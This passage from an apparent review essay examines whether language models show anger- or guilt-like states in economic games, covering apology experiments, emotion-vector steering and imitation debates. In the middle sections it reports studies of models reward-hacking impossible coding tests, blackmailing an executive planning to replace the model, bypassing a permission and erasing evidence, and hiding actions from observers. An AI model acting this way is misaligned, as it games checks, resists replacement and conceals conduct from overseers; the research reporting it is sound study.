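| Follows a rule never to break promises | never | never |

An experimenter who found the two breaking points could calculate θ from one and check it against the other. Ederer and Stremitzer's device would shift expectations after the promise. Telling the model that its message never arrived would also shift them, because an undelivered promise could not have raised anyone's expectations, although the model would still have made it.

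Guilt aversion is in some ways easier to test in models than in people. The experimenter can copy a conversation up to the moment of the promise and continue each copy separately under different conditions. Ederer and Stremitzer's dictators, by contrast, chose for good and poor odds side by side, which may have prompted some of them to give different answers. It is difficult, however, to measure the model's estimate of what its partner expects. Asking for it before the model chooses could change the choice, just as asking about feelings raised punishment in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the question should go to a separate copy. *Management Summary Research Study „Guilt and Fairness“* describes another way to avoid the problem, an experiment with people in which the predictions for guilt aversion do not rely directly on such beliefs.

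The trust game can also distinguish guilt aversion from a dislike of inequality. In *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, trustors believed that the experimenter would multiply their money by four, but the multiplier was sometimes two or six, and only the trustee knew this.

Suppose a trustor sends all of her $5, believes it will become $20, and expects $10 back. If the trustee actually holds $30, a guilt-averse trustee returns the $10 she expects, while one who dislikes inequality returns $15. If he holds only $10, a sufficiently guilt-averse trustee returns all of it, while one who dislikes inequality returns $5. Some people might follow whichever principle lets them keep more money, returning $10 in the first case and $5 in the second, a pattern called moral opportunism. The game could be given to a model as a prompt with few changes,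 though the model might recognise the published version.

Even a clear estimate of θ would not show what caused the behaviour. Lu and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on examples they generated from a chosen utility function, and the copies' choices moved closer to what that function predicts. A developer could presumably train guilt aversion into a model in the same way, as a rule about expectations.

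### Who apologises, and for what

Guilt should also affect behavior after a wrong. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied apologies in 8,640 Prisoner's Dilemma games with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. In each game, two agents running on the same model played each other. Payoffs were penalty points, so lower was better. In one version, each agent got 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got 10.

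The experimenters wrote the opening moves into the prompt instead of letting the agents play that round. For example, an agent might read that it had defected and its partner had cooperated. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and future benefit. After seeing each other's messages, both chose their next move. In most of the games, the prompt also described one earlier round and who had apologised after it.

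An agent with something like guilt should apologise after exploiting its partner and not after its partner has exploited it. The table gives the difference between these two apology rates in games where the earlier round was described. It then shows what both agents did after the first agent apologised. The last four columns also include games without that history.

| Model | Apology rate after own defection minus rate after partner's | Apologiser cooperates after own defection | Partner cooperates | Apologiser cooperates after mutual defection | Partner cooperates |
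|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +97 points | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | +95 points | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +14 points | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 points | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini came close to the pattern expected from guilt. They apologised almost every time they had defected, whether or not the partner had defected too, and rarely when they had not.

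Claude's apologies followed its own conduct less closely. After exploiting its partner, it apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23% if it alone had apologised. That looks more like reciprocity than remorse, although a person who has already said sorry may also feel less need to repeat it. Without history, the gap between Claude's two rates was larger, at 37 points. Claude sometimes apologised even after both agents had cooperated, but only in the version where each still lost 5 points. It may have been expressing regret about the result, as people do when nobody is to blame.

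Mistral apologised nearly every time its partner had exploited it. In these apologies it said that it regretted its choice and wanted to rebuild trust, even though it had cooperated. In games without history, it apologised after every unilateral defection, whether it or its partner had defected.

All these apologies are for acts the models did not commit. A person who reads "you defected" about a round she never played can only pretend to feel guilty. The difference between a real and an invented history is smaller for a model, because its own earlier moves also reach it only as text in the prompt. But the invented history may not match how the model would have played. A model that would never have defected is being asked to apologise for something out of character, and its cooperation in the next round may just be how it normally plays.

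### What an apology was worth

Frank's theory requires guilt to change what a person does, so a model's next move is better evidence of something like guilt than its apology. Gemini and GPT-5.5 almost always cooperated after apologising, but they apologised so consistently after defecting that there are no cases without an apology to compare. After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often if it had apologised (49%) than if it had not (94%).

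Ufeoshi and colleagues stress that these are associations, because the agents decided whether to apologise. Whatever made Claude apologise in a given run, such as a history in which both agents had been conciliatory, could also have made it cooperate. The apology was also part of the prompt for the next move, so a model that tries to be consistent with its own words would tend to cooperate after apologising. Inserting or deleting apologies at random could remove the first problem, but not the second.

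The agents could also have cooperated because they calculated that it would benefit them. The prompt described a repeated game, although the experiment ended after the next move, so agents had reason to expect a later benefit from repairing trust. One Gemini agent that kept its promise to cooperate gave future benefit as its reason. In general, the agents' stated reasons were of little help. When agents exploited a partner and said they had apologised to repair trust, about 74% of Claude's games continued with mutual cooperation, compared with only 23% of Mistral's.

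Some of the mismatch between words and actions may come from confusion about the option labels. The prompts called the moves Option A (defect) and Option B (cooperate), and in several messages Claude proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing Option A. An agent that defected after such a message did what it had proposed. In other games, Claude proposed Option B and defected anyway.

### Paying to make amends

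In the last 480 games, an apologising agent could take on some of its partner's penalty points. People regard apologies as more sincere when the person apologising gives something up, according to research that Ufeoshi and colleagues cite. The table covers the 30 games per model in which the prompt said the agent had exploited its partner. The last two columns count only the games in which the agent then took on points.

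| Model | Games with compensation | Average points taken over | Payer cooperates next | Partner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |

No model paid after mutual cooperation or after its partner had exploited it. Mistral was the only model that paid after mutual defection, and it did so every time.

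GPT-5.5 behaved most like a guilty person, since it admitted the wrong, paid compensation and then cooperated. Claude did the reverse of what guilt would suggest, as its games ended in mutual cooperation in 3 of the 14 cases where it had paid and in 9 of the 16 where it had only apologised. Claude also apologised more often when it had the option to pay, after all 30 of its defections compared with 17 of 30 when the prompt did not mention compensation.

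Gemini's agents forgave more often when they were paid. The partner cooperated in all 8 games with compensation but in only 4 of the 22 where Gemini apologised without paying, even though the apologising agent cooperated every time. This is what one would expect if giving up money makes an apology more convincing, but the agents again chose when to pay, so the difference may have another cause. Payment made no apparent difference to Mistral's partners, which defected in 29 of 30 games.

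Compensation could also come from a dislike of being ahead rather than from guilt. An agent that has exploited its partner has 0 penalty points against the partner's 10. Each point it takes over adds one to its own penalty and narrows the gap by two, so an agent whose dislike of being ahead (β) is above 0.5 keeps taking over points until both have 5. Gemini took over five points on average, and one of its agents wrote that it was sharing the penalty equally. An agent with this dislike takes over nothing when the penalties are already equal or its own is larger, which matches every model except Mistral. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters would need games in which chance gave the partner the 10 points. An agent that minds only the gap would take over just as many points in those games, while one with something like guilt would take over fewer.

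## What has been found inside the models?

Different causes could lead a model to write the same apology or refuse the same offer. Researchers can get closer to the cause by recording a model's internal activity and then changing it, as Tak and Lin did with small models. The most detailed work of this kind on emotions is Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

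### How Anthropic found the emotion vectors

As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. An emotion vector is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list. To find these patterns, the team chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude write short stories in which characters experience each one. They fed the stories back into the model, averaged its recorded activity for each emotion, and removed what these averages had in common with unemotional text.

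Lin and colleagues used a similar method, which starts from a subtraction:

anger vector ≈ average activity on anger texts − average activity on texts about other emotions.

Real models have thousands of numbers in each layer, but suppose the activity consisted of only two, which averaged (5, 2) on the anger texts and (1, 2) on the others. The anger vector is the difference, (4, 0), because only the first number differs between the two sets of texts. To see whether a new passage activates the vector, a researcher measures how far the model's activity lies in that direction. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of (4, 0) to its activity while it runs.

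Vectors found this way might respond only to emotional words, so the team tested them on other text. Across a large and varied set of documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. The team also wrote prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's answer and the "calm" vector became less active. Only the number changed, so the vectors must have responded to what it meant. Nobody seems to have run a similar test for the ultimatum game, such as lowering an offer from $5 to $1 and measuring the "angry" vector's activity.

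The team then gave Claude pairs from a list of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Claude tended to prefer the activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of these vectors while Claude read an option increased its preference for that option.

The "angry" vector also became active when a user asked for help getting young, lower-income people who spend heavily to use a product more. Claude was not the victim, so this resembles the indignation of an onlooker in the third-party punishment game. But this is a single example, and Claude had no chance to pay to punish anyone.

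### Steering towards desperation and anger

In one set of tests, Claude had to write code to impossible requirements, such as summing a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution could. It could still pass by exploiting a quirk of the test cases, which researchers call reward hacking. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, peaked as Claude considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed. Steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat more often, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less. The vectors therefore help cause the cheating, at least in this setting.

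Steering away from "calm" and steering towards "desperate" increased cheating by about the same amount. The first produced agitated text with outbursts in capital letters, but the second sometimes produced reasoning that read as composed and methodical. An emotion vector can therefore affect a choice without leaving any trace in the text, which makes what models write about their choices in games weaker evidence of why they made them. If a model breaks a promise and explains the decision in terms of payoffs, the explanation does not rule out an internal state like anger or guilt.

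The anger result comes from a different test, in which Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, though the released model rarely does so. Moderate steering towards anger raised that rate. With strong steering, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, losing its leverage.

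This looks a little like costly punishment, because the model hurt the executive and gave up its own advantage. It also shows why anger fails as a commitment device when nobody sees it coming. The strongly steered model never made the threat, so the executive had no chance to respond.

Strong steering may instead have produced this result by damaging the model's ability to plan. Lin and colleagues found that random vectors changed small models' choices as much as emotion vectors did, and Anthropic's summary of the blackmail study does not report a comparison with random vectors. But damage alone would not explain why "calm" and "desperate" moved the blackmail rate in opposite directions.

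If the effect of steering reverses as the steering gets stronger, the result of a game experiment depends on the strength the researchers choose. Lin's main results average over four strengths. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model in the study, choices shifted slightly in the human-like direction at the weakest strength (+0.7%) and slightly in the opposite direction at a moderate one (−2.0%), while the overall size of the shift grew.

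### Can a model hold a grudge?

Frank's farmer has to stay angry long enough to go to court, and a person who has cheated a friend has to feel guilty long enough to make amends. Anthropic found that Claude's emotion vectors mostly don't last in this way. They represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the passage Claude is reading or about to write. When Claude writes a story, for example, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end.

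In a repeated game, however, the model rereads the record of past rounds before every choice, so reading that the partner defected in round 2 could activate the "angry" vector in round 3 and again in round 10. This would look like a grudge, even though no mood had carried over between rounds. This may be why GPT-4 refused to cooperate again in Akata's experiment, although the payoffs explain its play equally well.

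A grudge of this kind depends on what the experimenter puts in the prompt. In Li's trust games, the prompt gave the average return so far, so no single betrayal stood out. An experimenter can also make a model respond to an offence that never happened. Ufeoshi got models to apologise for defections they had not committed. A model may also supply some of this information itself. Shi's agents rated their trust in each other after each round and carried the ratings forward, so a bad rating could act as a written grudge.

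Frank's argument can hold without a lasting mood, because the farmer's neighbour only has to know that straying cattle will make the farmer angry. The corresponding disposition in a model would lie in its parameters, which stay the same from one run to the next. If reading about a defection reliably activated the "angry" vector, and the vector reliably led to retaliation, the model would have the disposition that Frank's argument requires. Nobody has shown this, and the large effects of small changes in wording suggest that the link would not be very reliable.

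Guilt is harder to produce from a record. If a model breaks a promise to someone in one conversation and meets them in another, it has nothing to feel guilty about unless the second prompt mentions the first conversation. Even within a single conversation, guilt can prevent a broken promise only if the promise activates a guilt vector while the model is still deciding whether to break it.

Anthropic also found that the vectors come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text written mostly by people. This fits the earlier suggestion that tracking characters' emotions helps with that prediction. Later training teaches the model to play an assistant character. Developers cannot specify how that character should act in every situation, and the team suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining.

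This would explain how a model could refuse an unfair offer without being trained to. Developers would still have some influence over the result. In Sonnet 4.5, later training made vectors such as "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. A less exasperated model might punish less and a more reflective one might apologise more, but testing this would require running the games on the same model before and after the later training.

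### Emotions or kinds of situation?

In most of the stories used to find the "angry" vector, somebody has presumably wronged somebody else. Averaging keeps that shared element too, so the vector might represent "a person has treated someone badly" and have little to do with emotion.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) develops this objection. On this view, a model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences can be undone, and continues the way such situations usually do in text. Because people describe situations in emotional language, a search for emotions will find directions that partly overlap with these features. Steering with an emotion vector will still work, because it also changes how the model represents the situation.

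Peiris draws on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on its tests of the model. In tests of destructive actions, vectors for pleasant emotions made the model more destructive and vectors for unpleasant ones made it less so. Yet desperation, also unpleasant, rose before the model resorted to reward hacking. A vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait, made the model more careful, as did the one for "paranoia". Peiris thinks the common factor is a situation that calls for caution.

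In another test, the model had to prove something unprovable. Activity in the "desperation" vector rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Activity in the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors represent emotions, since the model had achieved nothing, but natural if they represent the situation of someone presenting finished work.

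These examples are suggestive, but a person can also be pleased with a wrong proof. Unpleasant emotions such as fear and anger can be expected to have different effects. In the human experiments Lin reviews, anger makes people keep bidding in an escalating auction and fear makes them stop. Peiris anticipates this reply and objects that a theory is hard to falsify if it can assign a new emotion to each behaviour. The objection is weaker for economic games, because Frank's theory predicts in advance that anger will increase refusals and guilt will increase kept promises.

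Peiris proposes to compare emotion vectors with features found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few simpler patterns, without choosing beforehand what those patterns represent. Anthropic used such features to study two episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done, but reported no emotion vectors for them. In one, the model got around a permission and erased the evidence. In the other, it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious.

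The main test is to measure the emotion vectors in these two episodes. If they stay flat while features for concealment are strongly active, something other than the emotion vectors is driving the behaviour. If they rise and fall with the concealment features, the emotional explanation remains plausible. The reverse test is to apply the autoencoder to the reward-hacking episodes. If features for hacking become active before desperation rises, desperation is probably a by-product.

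In the timing test, both hypotheses predict that features for the situation appear first, since people also recognise that they have been cheated before they get angry. Only a sign of the decision to cheat that appeared before desperation would count against desperation as its cause. Flat emotion vectors during concealment would show that emotion did not drive concealment, but not whether it drives refusals in the ultimatum game.

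Peiris also suggests running both methods on models that make strategic decisions, for example in simulated wars. Economic games would work just as well and have simpler payoffs.

Some of the objection also applies to the small-model experiments with games. Lin and colleagues checked whether their emotion texts differed in style. A program given only surface features, such as the shares of verbs and pronouns, identified the right emotion out of six 27% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, so style explains little of the difference between the texts. But the check did not cover the situations the texts describe, and an event that makes someone angry usually involves someone else's bad behaviour.

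The distinction matters less for Frank's argument than for monitoring dangerous models, Peiris's main concern. If a representation of "this partner cheated me" arises after a defection and makes the model pay to retaliate, it fits the earlier definition of a functional analogue of anger, whatever its label. The two hypotheses make different predictions when the emotion has nothing to do with the game. People's moods from unrelated events can change how they play, but a representation of the current situation should not be affected by an earlier one.

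### Measurements during economic games

Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that best accounted for the difference in Llama 3.1 8B's activity between the generous and selfish prompts in their dictator game. They kept 2,048 of more than eight million features and labelled many of them by the words each made the model more likely to write. They labelled features that promoted "split" or "equal" as fairness, those that promoted "zero" or "minimal" as self-interest, and those that promoted words such as "hate" or "fun" as sentiment.

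They then ran the generous prompt while setting selected features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. Changing the features most active in reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics problems, lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Changing the features most active in quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, lowered it by only 1.0 point, and changing randomly chosen features lowered it by 0.6.

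Intervening on the fairness and self-interest features changed how much the model gave, while intervening on the sentiment features had little effect. This is evidence against an emotional explanation of the model's generosity. Zhang and colleagues note that about 90% of the sentiment features were negative and suggest that the model's giving may have more to do with avoiding states such as guilt than with seeking satisfaction, but their intervention gives that idea little support.

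The steering vector described earlier combines these features. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards "generous" and 2.8% when steered towards "selfish". Steering hardly changed its numerical answers to three short reasoning puzzles, so the vector does not just push every number up or down.

In the ultimatum game, steering towards "generous" seems to have raised both the model's offers and the lowest offer it would accept. A generous responder would presumably accept less, so the steering vector seems closer to a preference for equal splits than to generosity. A responder with that preference can refuse $2 without being angry at the proposer.

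However, the dictator game is poorly suited to studying anger or guilt, because nobody has done anything wrong or promised anything. A feature that matters only after an offence would not show up in the comparison between the two prompts. The sentiment label also came from a hand-made dictionary, and Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024.

Kumar and colleagues looked for an emotional cause of the distrust that some of their copies of Qwen3-32B had learned from texts about exploitative users. Steering along emotion-related directions closed little of the gap in trust between these copies and the ones trained on texts about helpful users. The researchers also took a direction that separates true from false statements about cities and Spanish translations in the original model. Along this direction, each copy's internal activity was further towards "true" for the claims in its own training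 texts than for the competing claims. The distrust therefore seems to rest more on beliefs about people than on an emotional state, although a failed attempt to steer it away is weaker evidence than a successful one would be.

A model's beliefs about its partner can also change how it plays. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers trained simple programs called probes to read a model's belief about its opponent's strategy from its internal activity. When they steered that belief towards a different strategy in repeated games, the model's play moved closer to what suited the new belief in around 70% of trials. They conclude that the beliefs influence actions, but that the models make too little use of them.

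A probe like this could help test guilt aversion, because researchers could read a model's estimate of what its partner expects without asking it. But the probes in the experiment covered an opponent's strategy, hidden cards or secret word, so a probe for expectations would need its own training data.

Researchers have also steered Qwen 2.5 7B along directions for altruism and forgiveness (*Persona Vectors in Games*). This changed the model's choices, sometimes without a matching change in what it wrote. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the internal mechanisms behind emotional expression and ways to control them. It studied the emotion in a model's text, which can differ from what drives its choices, as the desperation results show.

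The closest work on promises is about deception. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the sentence in a model's reasoning at which it settles on deceiving someone. In one scenario, an investment adviser wavers between the client's interest and a higher commission, then decides to recommend the option that pays more commission. The paper computes the average difference between the model's activity in honest and deceptive versions of such sentences, at selected attention heads (components that pass information between words), and adds it back to steer the model. Like a trustee, the adviser can profit from someone else's trust, but it has made no promise.

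The same method could locate the sentence at which a model decides to break a promise, so that researchers could check whether a guilt vector was active just before it. No published study appears to have done this, or to have steered guilt in any economic game. Lin's six emotions did not include guilt, and the steering results in Anthropic's summary concern other emotions, such as desperation, anger and nervousness. Steering experiments in the ultimatum game provide some evidence about anger, but there is none on whether an unfair offer activates the anger vector by itself.

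## Are the models only imitating human text?

Until researchers show that an unfair offer sets off something like anger inside a model, imitation remains the simplest explanation for a refusal.

### The case for imitation

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, make this argument about a different game. Researchers had earlier reported that groups of models spontaneously settle on a shared name, as groups of people do. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup reminded them of anything in social science. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and identified the best move after a success, and many predicted that the group would converge on one option. The models in the earlier experiment may therefore have been repeating patterns in their training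 data about how people form conventions, and the results would look the same if they had developed the convention themselves.

The imitation argument is stronger for the ultimatum game because much more has been written about it. A model that has learned to continue such text can refuse an offer of $2 and call it insulting without having any internal state that responds to the stakes.

If models only imitate human text, they should play like people in the famous games. They should make mistakes when an experimenter changes the payoffs so that the well-known answer no longer fits, and their choices should shift when a new wording or persona resembles a different kind of text. Failing an altered game would be evidence of memorisation, but passing one would not rule out skilful imitation.

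### Do models recognise the experiment?

Newer models can usually tell what a simulation is meant to study. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) covers 576 social simulations with language models. Its researchers gave the instructions from these studies to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what each simulation was for. The models identified the purpose 65.2% of the time. The researchers counted a study as hiding its purpose if fewer than half of the models guessed it. None of the ultimatum and dictator game studies they could assess met that standard, and only about a tenth of the public goods studies did.

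Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that a model may recognise the game it is playing and still respond to the prompt as written rather than follow a known script. They ran the original naming experiment, so they have a stake in the question, but a later test supports them. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 small open models on several economic games and found that whether a model could name a game did not predict how it played.

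Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how naming the experiment in the prompt affects a model's behavior. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of the real participants go along with them. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along when the prompt described the exercise as a routine group task. When the prompt described it as a replication of Asch's experiment, the model conformed 83% of the time, often stating the correct answer before siding with the group. The rate fell to 39% when Bose replaced the lines with invented symbols.

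Naming a famous experiment can therefore produce its result without the social pressure that causes it in people. But the textbook task alone did not produce that result, even though the model had evidently learned about the experiment. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. The name may also act as an instruction to behave like a typical participant, so a prompt containing the words "ultimatum game" is a poor test of how a model would behave without them.

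### How human is their play in the famous games?

Bin Tareaf's models often failed to reproduce even the best-known results. Only one of the 12 made ultimatum offers close to the human average of 40%, and none matched people in the dictator game. Most contributed about as much as people do at the start of the public goods game, but none did by the last round. The best-known effect of punishment in this game is to raise contributions, but the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. These models were not copying the published results, though small models may be poor imitators.

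*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer match. It tested models on 121 two-player games that more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played in 2014. Players always got 10 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected, while the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone varied. Across the games, Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates correlated at 0.89 with people's. Qwen2.5 7B instead stayed close to the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

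Llama resembled people only when the researchers guided it through a series of reasoning steps and had a second model filter out illogical answers. When they simply asked for a choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human results were already available while they refined the method, so the match is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests.

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) tested whether models could predict how people play unpublished games. They generated 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and had people play them. They gave some models instructions built from human data on a few related games. These models predicted people's first choices better than game-theoretic equilibria did, and better than the same kind of model without the data. Imitation can therefore extend well beyond memorised results. But the unmodified models did worse, so being able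 to predict people with help does not mean a model will play like them by default.

### When the famous answer no longer pays

Bin Tareaf changed one rule of the 100-point ultimatum game, so that a responder who refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants points should then refuse any offer below 40. One who repeats the usual human pattern should refuse offers up to about 30 but accept 33 or 37. An angry responder would have no reason to accept 33 or 37 either, because refusing earns more points and also hurts the proposer.

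Each model received nine offers between 10 and 50 points, 20 times each, under both the old and the new rule. The table groups the models by how the new rule changed the highest offer they usually refused.

| Response to the new rule | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest | 1 |
| Moved the boundary part of the way in the right direction | 2 |
| Moved the boundary in the wrong direction | 2 |
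| Did not move the boundary | 3 |
| Had no boundary before, then refused offers up to 30 | 1 |
| Had no clear boundary under the new rule | 3 |

Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the test, got it right. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both rules, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Neither a payoff calculation nor anything like anger would lead to that choice, so Qwen3-8B was probably not responding to the situation.

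Bin Tareaf regards Qwen3-32B, which refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, as the clearest case of a memorised boundary. But the same pattern could come from a responder who does not mind being behind but slightly dislikes being ahead, with β = 0.2. If the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, refusing gives her 40 points and leaves her 40 ahead, which is worth 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32 to her. She therefore refuses 30 and accepts 33, as Qwen3-32B did. Changing the payment for refusing to, say, 60 could separate the two explanations, because a memorised boundary would stay near 30 while this responder's would move to 48.

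The same model, Qwen3-32B, showed stronger signs of following a script in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Bin Tareaf altered so that cooperating always earned more points. It cooperated in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in the final round of 32% of games. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, but in this version defecting only lost points.

Older models made cruder mistakes. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, extended the ultimatum game to as many as eight turns, with counteroffers. In one game, GPT-3.5 held all the money and offered Claude 2.1 $30 in exchange for $10. Claude 2.1 had no money to give, but it accepted and called the deal a fair trade, using the language of fairness without keeping track of who owned what.

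All of this evidence on altered payoffs comes from small or old models. It shows that some models reproduce familiar patterns even when the incentives favor a different choice, but not how the strongest current models would respond.

### How much do wording and persona matter?

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven games, changing the story but not the payoffs. They tested GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama models. For each model, they used some of the versions to fit a simple formula that predicted its choices from the payoffs. They then applied the formula to a new version and compared the results with those of a formula fitted directly to that version. Their measure of the difference runs from 0, when the results are the same, to 1, when they do not overlap.

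The average was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but 0.46 for the public goods game, 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the trust game. The games most often used to study fairness and trust were therefore among the most sensitive to wording. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average over all games by 13%, but raised it by 21% in the ultimatum game.

Imitation predicts this pattern, because people write differently about sharing a bonus with a colleague than about dividing money with a stranger. But people also play differently when the story changes, as the sellers and buyers in the first section did. Dong and colleagues had no human players for comparison, so their results can't show that the models depend on wording more than people do.

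When Bin Tareaf listed the two moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40. A model acting on anger, a trained norm or a payoff calculation should not respond this way, and neither should one that imitates people well. This result was not typical. Changes that left the information the same had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes that added or altered content, such as a new persona or an instruction to reason.

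Giving a model a persona can greatly change how it plays. In Bin Tareaf's study, two models that cooperated in every round without a persona never cooperated when given a self-interested one. In Bianchi's longer ultimatum game, GPT-4 almost never got more than half of the $100 as the second player. When the prompt told it to be cunning and insult its opponent, it came out ahead in 82% of the games that did not end in a tie, but its average payoff stayed at about $49 because more negotiations ended without a deal.

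These results are what we would expect if models play whatever character the prompt describes. But not all models change so easily. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o in some prompts that it was purely self-interested, and in others that it weighed its own interest against what would happen if everyone acted as it did. It cooperated at high rates under both descriptions, probably because its developer's training outweighed the persona.

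### Dispositions that come from training

Affonso found that models from different developers and generations diverge on cooperation, even as they converge in competitive games. Bin Tareaf found a similar divergence within one company's models. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while its successor Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in all of them. If models only imitated human text, those trained on similar text should play alike, so these differences suggest that later training sets a model's disposition. This is only indirect evidence, because the training text may also have changed between generations.

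Lu and colleagues tested the idea directly by training copies of GPT-4o to have different dispositions. They gave each copy 400 worked examples from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. The "rational" copy learned to maximise its own expected points. The "moral" copy learned to give equal weight to its own expected points and the points it would earn if the other player used the same strategy.

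Suppose each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 90 and one who cooperates alone gets 34. A player is equally likely to move first or second and expects 33% of first movers to cooperate. Defecting against a cooperative first mover earns 9 extra points in about one game in six, or about 1.5 points per game on average. But if both players cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would average (34 + 90)/2 = 62 points, 19 fewer than if both always cooperated. After the other player cooperates, the rational copy should therefore defect because that earns it more points, while the moral copy should cooperate because both players would do worse if both defected when moving second.

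Both copies changed as intended in the game they had trained on. Across six sets of payoffs, the rational copy never returned cooperation, and the moral copy returned it 89% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the original GPT-4o.

The training also changed how the models played the ultimatum game, which was not in the examples. The table shows how often responders accepted an unequal split of 100 points. If a responder refused, both players got 10 points.

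| Offer to the responder | People | GPT-4o | "Rational" copy | "Moral" copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 35 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

A responder who maximises her own points accepts every offer in this table. The rational copy refused most offers of 25 and below, giving up as much as 15 points. We would probably assume that a person who played this way was angry about the low offers, but this copy had trained on self-interested reasoning, with no examples of anger or of unfair offers.

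The copy may have learned a habit of making the uncooperative choice when it moves second, and carried it over to the ultimatum game. All 400 examples ended with that choice, because a self-interested second mover in the Prisoner's Dilemma always defects. But a habit alone would not explain why the copy accepted the better offers. Whatever the cause, a model can refuse offers at a cost to itself, and do so more often as the offers get worse, without anyone training it to refuse. This pattern is therefore weaker evidence of an anger-like state than it seems.

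The rational copy also repaid trust 55% of the time, although keeping the money always paid more. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the training did not produce fully consistent agents and suggest that some of the mismatch comes from the small set of examples.

The copies' dispositions also carried over to decisions outside these games. When setting prices against a competitor, the rational copy charged the price that standard theory predicts for competing sellers if the prompt emphasised competition. The moral copy charged less. So carry-over from one situation to another is not enough to identify an emotion.

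How far such training generalises is uncertain. *MoralReason* (2025) discusses earlier work by Tennant and colleagues, who rewarded models for following moral principles in simple games. The trained models applied the principles in other games, but those games were so similar to the training games that the result is weak evidence of a general moral disposition.

### Free riding while punishing strangers

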